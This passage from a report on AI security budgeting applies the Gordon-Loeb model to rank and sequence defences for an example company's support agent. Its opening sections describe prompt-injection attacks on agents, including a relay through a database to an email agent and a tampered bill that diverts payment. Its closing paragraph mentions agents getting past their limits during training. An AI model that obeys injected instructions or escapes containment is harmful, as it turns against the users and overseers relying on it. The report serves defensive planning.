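Simpler versions may lose the benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a check on commands that borrowed CaMeL's main principle but left out most of the system, and the check barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper also tested Progent, which sets detailed limits on an agent's permissions. Progent made the agent 64% to 75% less useful on three of four models and brought no measurable gain in security. Only Meta-SecAlign, the model trained to resist injection, did measurably better. That advantage may not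 hold against attackers who adapt, since Nasr and colleagues' attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time.

Connecting several agents creates another gap. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), one agent reads a database containing an injection and passes the text to an email agent. The email agent treats the message as a trusted request, so its planning model reads the attacker's instruction directly. The paper extends CaMeL to cover such cases and predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

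No design of this kind can detect false information. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, and an attacker has changed the bill, the agent will follow the user's request and pay the attacker. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems have this weakness.

That limit matters for the example company because its agent has no trusted user. The customer's email is both the request and the untrusted text. Engineers could instead write the plan themselves, with fixed steps to find the order number in the email, check the purchase, and refund the card used to pay. A model would supply only the order number. An attacker could no longer redirect the money to another account, but a dishonest customer could still claim that a parcel never arrived. The agent also couldn't handle requests that the engineers hadn't foreseen.

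### Ordinary security measures

Most known attacks on AI servers and packages exploited ordinary weaknesses, so ordinary defences should stop many of them. The table compares these defences with the attacks of 2025 and 2026.

| Measure | Likely effect on those attacks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of AI software | None directly, but a company can't protect a server it has forgotten | Staff time to keep it current |
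| Separate login in front of each server | Blocks attackers without an account, unless the login system has its own flaw | Setting it up and managing accounts |
| No access from the public internet | Blocks direct attacks from outside, but not from an infected laptop inside | A private connection for remote staff and outside services |
| Spending caps | Limit the bill from a stolen key, but not the theft of data | Legitimate work stops when it reaches the cap |
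| Fixed package versions and a delay before updates | Would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM packages on PyPI | Urgent security fixes need an exception |
| Signed packages | Would probably have missed the October package, which came through LiteLLM's own release process | Low if suppliers already sign their packages |

The incident reports alone aren't enough to turn these judgements into percentages, because they don't compare companies that took a measure with similar companies that didn't. Insurers could make that comparison with their claims data, but they would have to account for other precautions, because a company that takes its servers off the internet probably takes those too.

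VulnCheck's data on 495 exploited flaws give a rough limit on the benefit of faster patching. About 77% of the flaws had no known exploitation until after the day of publication, and 61% had none until more than a month after. Patching everything on the first day instead of within a month would therefore get a company ahead of the first known attack on at most another 16% of these flaws. The gain could be larger for AI servers, since attackers reached Langflow decoys within 20 hours. Late patching is still worthwhile, because a company is rarely the first victim and attackers often keep using a flaw for years.

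Short-lived keys expire soon after the system issues them. The intruder who attacked LiteLLM in October took about four and a half hours to start testing stolen cloud keys. One-hour keys would have expired by then, but one-day keys would still have worked. The intruder who published a tampered release of Cline used a token at least eight days after stealing it, so even a one-day limit would have prevented that release. Short-lived keys help much less while an intruder is still on the server, because the intruder can copy each new key. Engineers also have to automate renewal, or the company's own systems will stop working when their keys expire.

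Spending caps should cover everything an agent uses, as well as the bill from the model provider. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations. Cohen recommends budgets for each user and session, limits on the number of steps, and an automatic cut-off for abnormal use.

### Should companies assume that the model will be fooled?

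OWASP's project leaders advise companies to stop trying to build a model that nobody can manipulate, and instead to design the surrounding system so that nothing critical breaks when an attacker fools the model. Hayes agrees and would spend less on checking the model's input and more on limiting what it can reach. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with attacks spread over several messages. The attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, and Cisco similarly concluded that protection has to be outside the model.

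Larry Maccherone of Lumenize accepts the advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more approval steps and policy checks. An agent behaves differently every time it runs, so nobody can inspect all its behaviour in advance. He would rather have systems that detect failures quickly, find the cause and adapt.

The evidence supports part of this objection. People approve dangerous commands without reading them, and Progent removed most of an agent's usefulness without making it measurably safer. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) also found that commercial agents often give users a choice between constant permission requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

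Some limits don't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. A refund cap limits losses whether the agent makes a mistake or obeys an attacker, and it doesn't affect refunds below the cap. Fast detection may be enough for small refund fraud, but not for leaked customer records, which the company can't get back.

Anthropic's Claude Security scans a company's code for flaws and suggests patches for people to review, so an AI system can do useful security work without permission to change live software. Maccherone's concern that limits will stop AI from helping with defence is strongest in an emergency, when attackers arrive within a day and waiting for a reviewer could take too long. The example company could let an AI system disconnect an exposed server without approval, because staff can easily reconnect it, but require a person to approve any change to the code.

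## How should a small budget be divided, and in what order should defences be built?

The example company has estimated what each threat costs it and how much of that cost each defence might remove. It now has to decide how much to spend, which defences to buy and which to build first.

### A ceiling on spending

The standard model of security spending comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It describes a company that protects one set of information against one threat:

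net benefit = (v − S) × L − z

Here z is the new spending, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without it, and S is the chance that an attack still succeeds with it. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, so v × L is the expected loss before any new spending. The company should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

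The model assumes that each dollar reduces the expected loss by less than the one before, so the company should stop spending well before it has removed the whole threat. One of the functions that Gordon and Loeb consider is S = v ÷ (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. With their values of α = 0.00001 and an expected loss of $400,000, the first $100,000 of spending halves the expected loss, saving $200,000. A second $100,000 would save only about $67,000. The company should therefore stop at $100,000, or 25% of the initial expected loss.

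For two broad families of functions, Gordon and Loeb prove that the best amount to spend is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the result to many other functions. For the example company, the limit is 37% of $285,000, or about $105,000.

For the second family, with one set of figures, a company should spend nothing on protecting information that an attack would reach less than about 10% of the time, because it is already safe enough. The company should also spend nothing if an attack would succeed more than about 70% of the time, because a useful improvement would cost too much. It should therefore base its spending on how much a defence lowers the expected loss, rather than on how exposed a system is.

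The 37% limit depends on the shape of the function. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considers threats that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed amount b, with S = v × (1 − z/b)^k. The best amount to spend can reach 44% of the expected loss when k is 3, and it approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. If the function can be slightly less smooth than the original model requires, k can fall towards 1 and the best amount can approach 100%. Each dollar then removes nearly as much risk as the one before until the threat is gone, so the company has little reason to stop early.

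The limit can also fail when attackers respond to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who decides whether an attack is worthwhile. In that model, the defender's best spending level can jump from nothing to as much as the whole potential loss, because a defence that is slightly too weak may not deter the attacker at all.

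Real defences also have to be bought in whole units, whereas the original model lets a company buy security one dollar at a time. Suppose the example company could spend $30,000 to isolate and patch its servers, which would remove $64,000 of the $80,000 it expects to lose each year from a takeover of its workflow server. The cost is 37.5% of the expected loss, slightly above the limit, but the company should still spend the money because the expected saving is more than twice the cost.

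*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the model to agents and warns that a company spending more than about a third of the expected harm is "over-insuring". That is too strong as a general rule, given the counterexamples. The paper's more useful warning is that elaborate review of low-stakes actions removes little harm, so it is the wrong place to spend even when total spending is below the limit.

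Gordon, Loeb and their colleague Lei Zhou still recommend the 37% ceiling for threats that AI has made worse, according to Maryland Smith's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They advise companies to keep updating their estimates of attack probability, loss and the effect of defences. They also suggest counting harm to customers and partners. If that doubled the example company's expected loss, the ceiling would double to about $210,000.

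The original model excludes catastrophic losses and assumes that a company cares only about its average loss. A company that wants to avoid ruin might sensibly spend more than 37% of its expected loss. But the ceiling could also be far too high, because insurers' figures suggest that an expected loss of $285,000 a year is a lot for a firm of this size. If the expected loss were a tenth of that, the ceiling would be about $10,500. Isolating the servers would then cost $30,000 and reduce expected losses by only $6,400 a year, so the company should do little beyond changing settings that are free to change.

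### Choosing defences when money and time are both short

Suppose the company has $90,000 and 12 weeks of engineering time. The next table lists six defences it could build. All the figures are invented to illustrate the method, and the costs cover the first year.

| Defence | Cost | Weeks | Loss removed per year | Removed per dollar | Removed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: inventory, isolated servers and fast patching | $30,000 | 4 | $64,000 | $2.13 | $16,000 |
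| Caps: key limits and spending caps | $10,000 | 2 | $21,000 | $2.10 | $10,500 |
| Permissions: narrower agent permissions and approvals | $25,000 | 5 | $64,500 | $2.58 | $12,900 |
| Filter: a filter for prompt injection | $60,000 | 2 | $22,500 | $0.38 | $11,250 |
| Leak prevention: checks on data leaving the company | $50,000 | 3 | $30,000 | $0.60 | $10,000 |
| Pinning: fixed versions and signed packages | $20,000 | 3 | $20,000 | $1.00 | $6,700 |

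Narrower permissions are the only defence that works on more than one threat. They remove $52,500 of the expected loss from injection and $12,000 of the expected loss from leaks through staff use of AI.

Consultants often rank defences by the risk they remove per dollar. CDW, a technology reseller that sells such rankings, recommends this method in *Who Should Pay for AI Security?* (2026) and criticises companies that spread money evenly. The example supports the criticism, because the company could afford only the caps if it gave each of its five threats an equal share of $18,000.

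Staff time is also limited. *Security Budgets Stagnate as AI Threats Multiply* (Quinn) describes a survey of security chiefs by the investment firm Team8, in which 62% named staff shortages as an obstacle to patching critical flaws on time, compared with 32% who named missing patches. A company therefore needs to compare defences by both money and staff time. The filter, for example, ranks last per dollar but third per week of engineers' time, because the company would buy it from a supplier and engineers would have little to build.

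With two limits, neither ranking is guaranteed to produce the best combination. There are only 64 combinations of six defences, so a spreadsheet can check them all. The table shows the most informative ones and includes a column for a company that assumes injection will never happen.

| Combination | Cost | Weeks | Loss removed | Loss removed if injection never happens | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
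| Isolation, caps, permissions | $65,000 | 11 | $149,500 | $97,000 | Yes |
| Isolation, permissions, pinning | $75,000 | 12 | $148,500 | $96,000 | Yes |
| Isolation, caps, leak prevention | $90,000 | 9 | $115,000 | $115,000 | Yes |
| Isolation, permissions, leak prevention | $105,000 | 12 | $152,500 | $100,000 | No, $15,000 over |
| Isolation, caps, permissions, pinning | $85,000 | 14 | $169,500 | $117,000 | No, two weeks over |

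Isolation, caps and permissions are the best affordable combination. Together they cut the expected annual loss by $149,500, or a little over half. Using pinning instead of caps would cut it by $1,000 less, but nobody can estimate these losses that precisely, so the two combinations are effectively tied. Caps are still the better buy because they cost $10,000 less than pinning and take a week less.

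The last two rows show that engineering time limits the company more than money does. With unlimited money but still only 12 weeks, it could remove at most $152,500, just $3,000 more than it does now. With two more weeks and the same money, it could add pinning and remove another $20,000 a year. A manager who wants to help this team should therefore offer it an engineer before a bigger budget.

### Why the benefits of defences don't simply add up

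The totals above would be wrong if the company added the reductions from defences against the same threat. Permissions remove 70% of the loss from injection and the filter removes 30%, so adding them would imply that together they remove all of it, which is not credible.

If the defences work independently, the company should multiply the shares of the loss that each one leaves. Narrowing the agent's permissions leaves 30% of the loss and the filter leaves 70% of that, so 21% remains. Together they remove $59,250 of the $75,000. Once the company has narrowed the permissions, the $60,000 filter removes only another $6,750 a year.

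Permissions and leak prevention overlap in the same way. Separately, they remove 20% and 50% of the loss from leaks, so with both in place 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, remains. Together they save $36,000 rather than the $42,000 sum of their separate savings, and the table uses the lower figure.

Even multiplication can overstate the combined benefit, because the filter might stop mostly crude attacks that the permission limits would have made harmless anyway. Defences against different threats can overlap too. Isolating the workflow server also protects the model keys stored there, so the caps would prevent less loss. If enough key thefts start on that server, pinning would become a better third choice than the caps.

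The risks from separate threats can't always be added together either. Gordon and Loeb give an example in which two independent threats have an 80% and a 90% chance of occurring, each succeeds 10% of the time, and a second breach does no further damage. The chance of a loss is 16.28%, not the 17% that comes from adding the two threats' separate chances of 8% and 9%. The difference is small here but grows when attacks are more likely to succeed.

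### What happens if the company ignores injection

The company has never seen an attacker inject instructions into its support agent. If it ranks threats only by what it has observed, it will set the expected loss from injection to zero. Narrower permissions would then cut expected losses by only $12,000 a year, and the best combination would be isolation, caps and leak prevention, which would cut them by $115,000.

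If the original estimate of 0.05 injections a year was right, a company that makes that choice gives up $34,500 a year. The opposite mistake is cheaper, because a company that narrows its agent's permissions and never faces an injection gives up $18,000 a year compared with leak prevention and spends $25,000 less.

To make this choice, the company only needs to know whether to expect an injection more often than about once in 58 years, or 0.017 a year. Above that rate, permissions remove more expected loss than leak prevention does (the two are equal when 0.7 × $1.5 million × frequency + $12,000 = $30,000). The estimate of 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years, leaves some room for error. But two of the five starting beliefs considered earlier gave a frequency of only 0.009 after two quiet years, and under those the company would choose leak prevention. It should spend its time working out whether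 the rate is above or below the threshold rather than refining the 0.05 estimate.

Two simpler rules happen to give these same combinations. A company that tackles threats in order of severity would start with poisoned packages, then injection, then the server takeover. Buying the best defence against each would use all 12 weeks and remove $148,500. A company that goes by frequency would start with stolen keys, then leaks, then the server takeover, and remove $115,000. Ranking by severity does better here only because the invented figures include an effective and cheap defence against injection, narrower permissions. If those cost $65,000 instead of $25,000, the company couldn't afford them alongside isolation.

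These comparisons assume that the company will lose any money it doesn't spend. If it can keep the money, it should ask whether each defence is worth its price. Leak prevention costs $50,000 and reduces losses by $30,000 a year, so it takes 20 months to pay for itself, or longer if it needs a yearly licence. A company that ignored injection and cared only about the first year would buy isolation and the caps and keep the other $50,000.

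### The order of work

A defence does nothing until it is finished, so the order of work affects how much the company loses in the meantime. Suppose the same engineers build isolation, caps and permissions one after another. Isolation prevents $64,000 of losses a year, or about $1,230 a week. If it takes four weeks to build, the company loses about $4,900 that isolation would have prevented. The total for each order is the sum of these losses across all three defences.

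| Order of work | Avoidable loss during the 11 weeks |
|---|---|
| Isolation, permissions, caps | $20,500 |
| Isolation, caps, permissions | $21,000 |
| Permissions, isolation, caps | $21,700 |
| Caps, isolation, permissions | $21,800 |
| Permissions, caps, isolation | $22,600 |
| Caps, permissions, isolation | $23,000 |

Defences should be built in order of benefit per week of work, starting with the highest. For example, building isolation before permissions delays the permissions by four weeks, which costs 4 × $64,500 ÷ 52, or about $5,000. Building permissions first delays isolation by five weeks, which costs 5 × $64,000 ÷ 52, or about $6,200, so isolation should go first. The same comparison works for every pair of neighbouring defences in the plan.

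Building the defences in the worst order instead of the best adds a one-time cost of only $2,500. Choosing leak prevention instead of permissions costs $34,500 every year if the injection estimate is right. The company should therefore put more effort into deciding what to build than into deciding the order. Order matters more in longer programmes. If each project took ten times as long, the worst order would cost $25,000 more than the best.

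Some tasks also depend on others. The company can't put a limit on a key that nobody knows about, so the inventory should come before the caps. It can't restrict the support agent to one customer's record until it has a reliable way to identify the customer. The differences in the table are small, so if a dependency forces the company to build the caps before the permissions, that order would cost it less than $500.

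Splitting a defence into smaller pieces can save more than reordering whole ones. Setting a daily limit in a model provider's account might take an engineer one day. If that day brings $10,000 of the caps' $21,000 benefit, it is worth $50,000 per five-day week of work, three times as much as isolation. The company should do it on the first morning. The same goes for taking the gateway off the public internet, capping total refunds each day, and making programmers' tools wait a few days before they install a new package version. That wait provides part of the benefit of pinning, which is too large a project to fit the schedule in full.

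### Keeping a reserve and knowing when to rank again

The chosen plan leaves $25,000 and one week of engineering time. No other defence on the list fits into one week, so the company might as well hold both in reserve. The money would pay for one investigation at the median cost in Verizon's insurance data. The week would let engineers meet CISA's three-day deadline for an urgent flaw without stopping the rest of the plan.

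CDW argues that each new frontier model brings new ways to find and exploit flaws, so an annual budget can't keep up. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws and left some security teams with repairs they hadn't budgeted for. But a team that rewrites its plan after every alarming announcement would finish little. The team can avoid this by deciding in advance which events justify a new ranking.

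| Event | Effect on the example company's plan |
|---|---|
| A serious injection succeeds | The estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.24 a year. A filter added to narrower permissions would then remove about $32,000 a year instead of $7,000. |
| Attackers start using a flaw in the gateway or workflow server | Engineers patch at once and check for a break-in, then raise the expected frequency of a takeover. |
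| Evidence doubles the expected frequency of poisoned packages | Pinning removes $40,000 a year and replaces the caps in the best combination. |
| The support agent gets a new tool or new data | An injection could cost more, so permissions need another review before the change goes live. |
| The company switches to another model | Old test results no longer apply to the agent. |
| A defence takes much longer than planned | Its benefit per week falls, and another one may deserve to go first. |

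The threats should also be ranked again once the plan is finished. With isolation, caps and permissions in place, the server takeover drops from first to fourth, with an expected loss of $16,000. Leaks through staff use of AI now come first at $48,000, and poisoned packages come second at $40,000. Pinning should still be the next purchase because it breaks even in its first year, whereas leak prevention would cost $50,000 and reduce expected losses by $24,000.

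### What official guidance says about order

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile comes closest to official American advice on the order in which to build defences. Megas and colleagues organise it around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For each desired outcome under these functions, they propose a separate priority for each of the profile's three areas (Secure, Defend and Thwart).

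The draft assumes that an organisation already has a security programme to which AI can be added. This agrees with the example plan, in which the first project is an inventory, isolation and patching, which a company would need even without AI. The assumption is also a reason for a company without such a programme to start elsewhere.

The priority NIST gives an outcome can't replace the calculation above. Two companies could both treat control of an agent's permissions as urgent, but one might need a day to change a setting and the other five weeks to rebuild its customer login. NIST wrote the profile for any organisation that uses AI, so it can't account for such differences. The example company could use the profile to look for missing defences, then add its own costs, weeks of work and expected losses.

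The priorities may still change. NIST discussed the draft with outside experts in January 2026, according to Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. NIST planned to release a fuller public draft that year, with links to more resources.

### How organisations spend their money

AI is the top priority for new security money in surveys from 2026, but estimates of how much new money there is differ. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports 5% growth, based on a survey by the research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026), by the consulting firm BCG, reports 12% growth in 2025. In *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), a survey by the consulting firm PwC, 84% of security and finance leaders expect their budgets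 to rise.

Total spending can grow while most companies have flat budgets. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* reports that 55% of the 500 security executives in the IANS survey had kept their budgets flat or cut them. Such companies have to take money for AI from other spending. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) reports that some organisations surveyed by RH-ISAC, an information-sharing group, paid for AI work by moving existing funds.

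"AI spending" can mean automating security work rather than protecting AI systems. In the IANS survey, 69% of executives named AI as a priority for new money, but Jones lists such automation as one of the two main uses. Buying an AI tool that sorts alerts may be sensible, but it won't stop the example company's support agent from paying a fraudulent refund.

Few companies seem to have built the defences that protect agents. In BCG's survey, 31% of the 70 respondents to one question managed and regularly replaced their passwords and keys, 17% limited what agents could do, and 16% had a way to detect prompt injection. BCG also reports that 23% monitored or logged their agents.

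BCG also found that companies with more of these defences reported less harm. For each of three AI threats, 18% to 29% of companies with at least seven defences reported significant harm, compared with 30% to 46% of those with three or fewer. But the first group had only 18 respondents and the second had 26, so one answer could move a figure by four to six percentage points. Companies with at least seven AI defences probably also have better security in general, so the survey can't show how much harm the defences prevented.

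Many companies also haven't finished basic security work. Half of the security leaders in PwC's survey named attacks on AI systems among the threats they were least prepared for. Yet the average company had put in place only three of seven basic measures to protect its data, and only 5% had fully implemented all seven. David Soto, security chief at Trellix, said in IT Brew's *What senior cybersecurity execs are considering for 2027 budgets* that he was focusing on fundamentals for 2027. Trellix sells security products, but so do most firms that recommend more advanced defences.

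Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security says in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026) that many teams are spending on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes while their companies work out how they will use AI. That is a reasonable temporary rule when nobody knows what the agents will be doing in six months, because any estimate of attack frequency would soon be out of date. The rule is harder to defend once the company has settled on its systems and could estimate how often they face attacks.

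The surveys also help to check whether $90,000 is realistic. In the RH-ISAC survey, security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue, which would be $300,000 for a company with revenue of $40 million. Jones puts security spending at about $1 million for companies with revenue of up to $100 million. The example company would therefore spend between 9% and 30% of its security budget on this plan. A 30% share would be hard to justify to a finance chief unless much of the work, such as patching and isolating servers, also protected non-AI systems.

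### A start-up, a bank and a frontier AI developer

A start-up usually has fewer engineers to spare. With $40,000 and six weeks, its best choice from the same list is isolation and the caps, which remove $85,000 a year. But a start-up that hasn't finished its product can design narrow permissions from the beginning. If that takes two weeks instead of five, the benefit per week rises to about $32,000, twice that of isolation, and permissions should come first. A start-up may also find money easier to get than time. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 71% of companies with venture capital increased their security budgets, compared with 52% of listed companies.

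A bank has far more to lose from leaked records than the example company does. If leaks cost it ten times as much and every other figure stayed the same, leak prevention alone would remove $300,000 a year in losses, and the best combination would be caps, permissions and leak prevention. The plan would no longer include isolating the servers, even though the threat to them would be as large as before.

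In practice, a bank couldn't leave its servers exposed, because its regulators expect certain safeguards whatever the calculation favours. It should pay for those first and apply the method to the remaining money and time. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* describes NIST's profile as a complement to the risk frameworks that banks already use, so a bank can add AI threats to its existing process instead of creating a second one. Banks may also need to change how they divide spending between prevention and reaction. In PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights* for financial firms, only 24% spent significantly more on preventing attacks than on reacting to them.

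For a frontier AI developer, the largest possible losses include the theft of model weights and harm to people who have never been its customers. The 37% ceiling doesn't apply, because the model behind it excludes catastrophic losses. Ranking by benefit per week could also mislead a developer, because it would keep placing quick repairs above long projects with uncertain benefits. Protecting weights against a government, for example, might take years of work on hardware, buildings and staff vetting. The developer can prevent this by giving such projects their own staff and budget, and using the ranking only for the rest.

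A developer also has to plan for its own agents getting past their limits during training and testing. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA have published ten voluntary practices for such incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. One is to confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Before starting a training run, a developer needs a way to stop and contain the agent, even if another defence would remove more expected loss per week.
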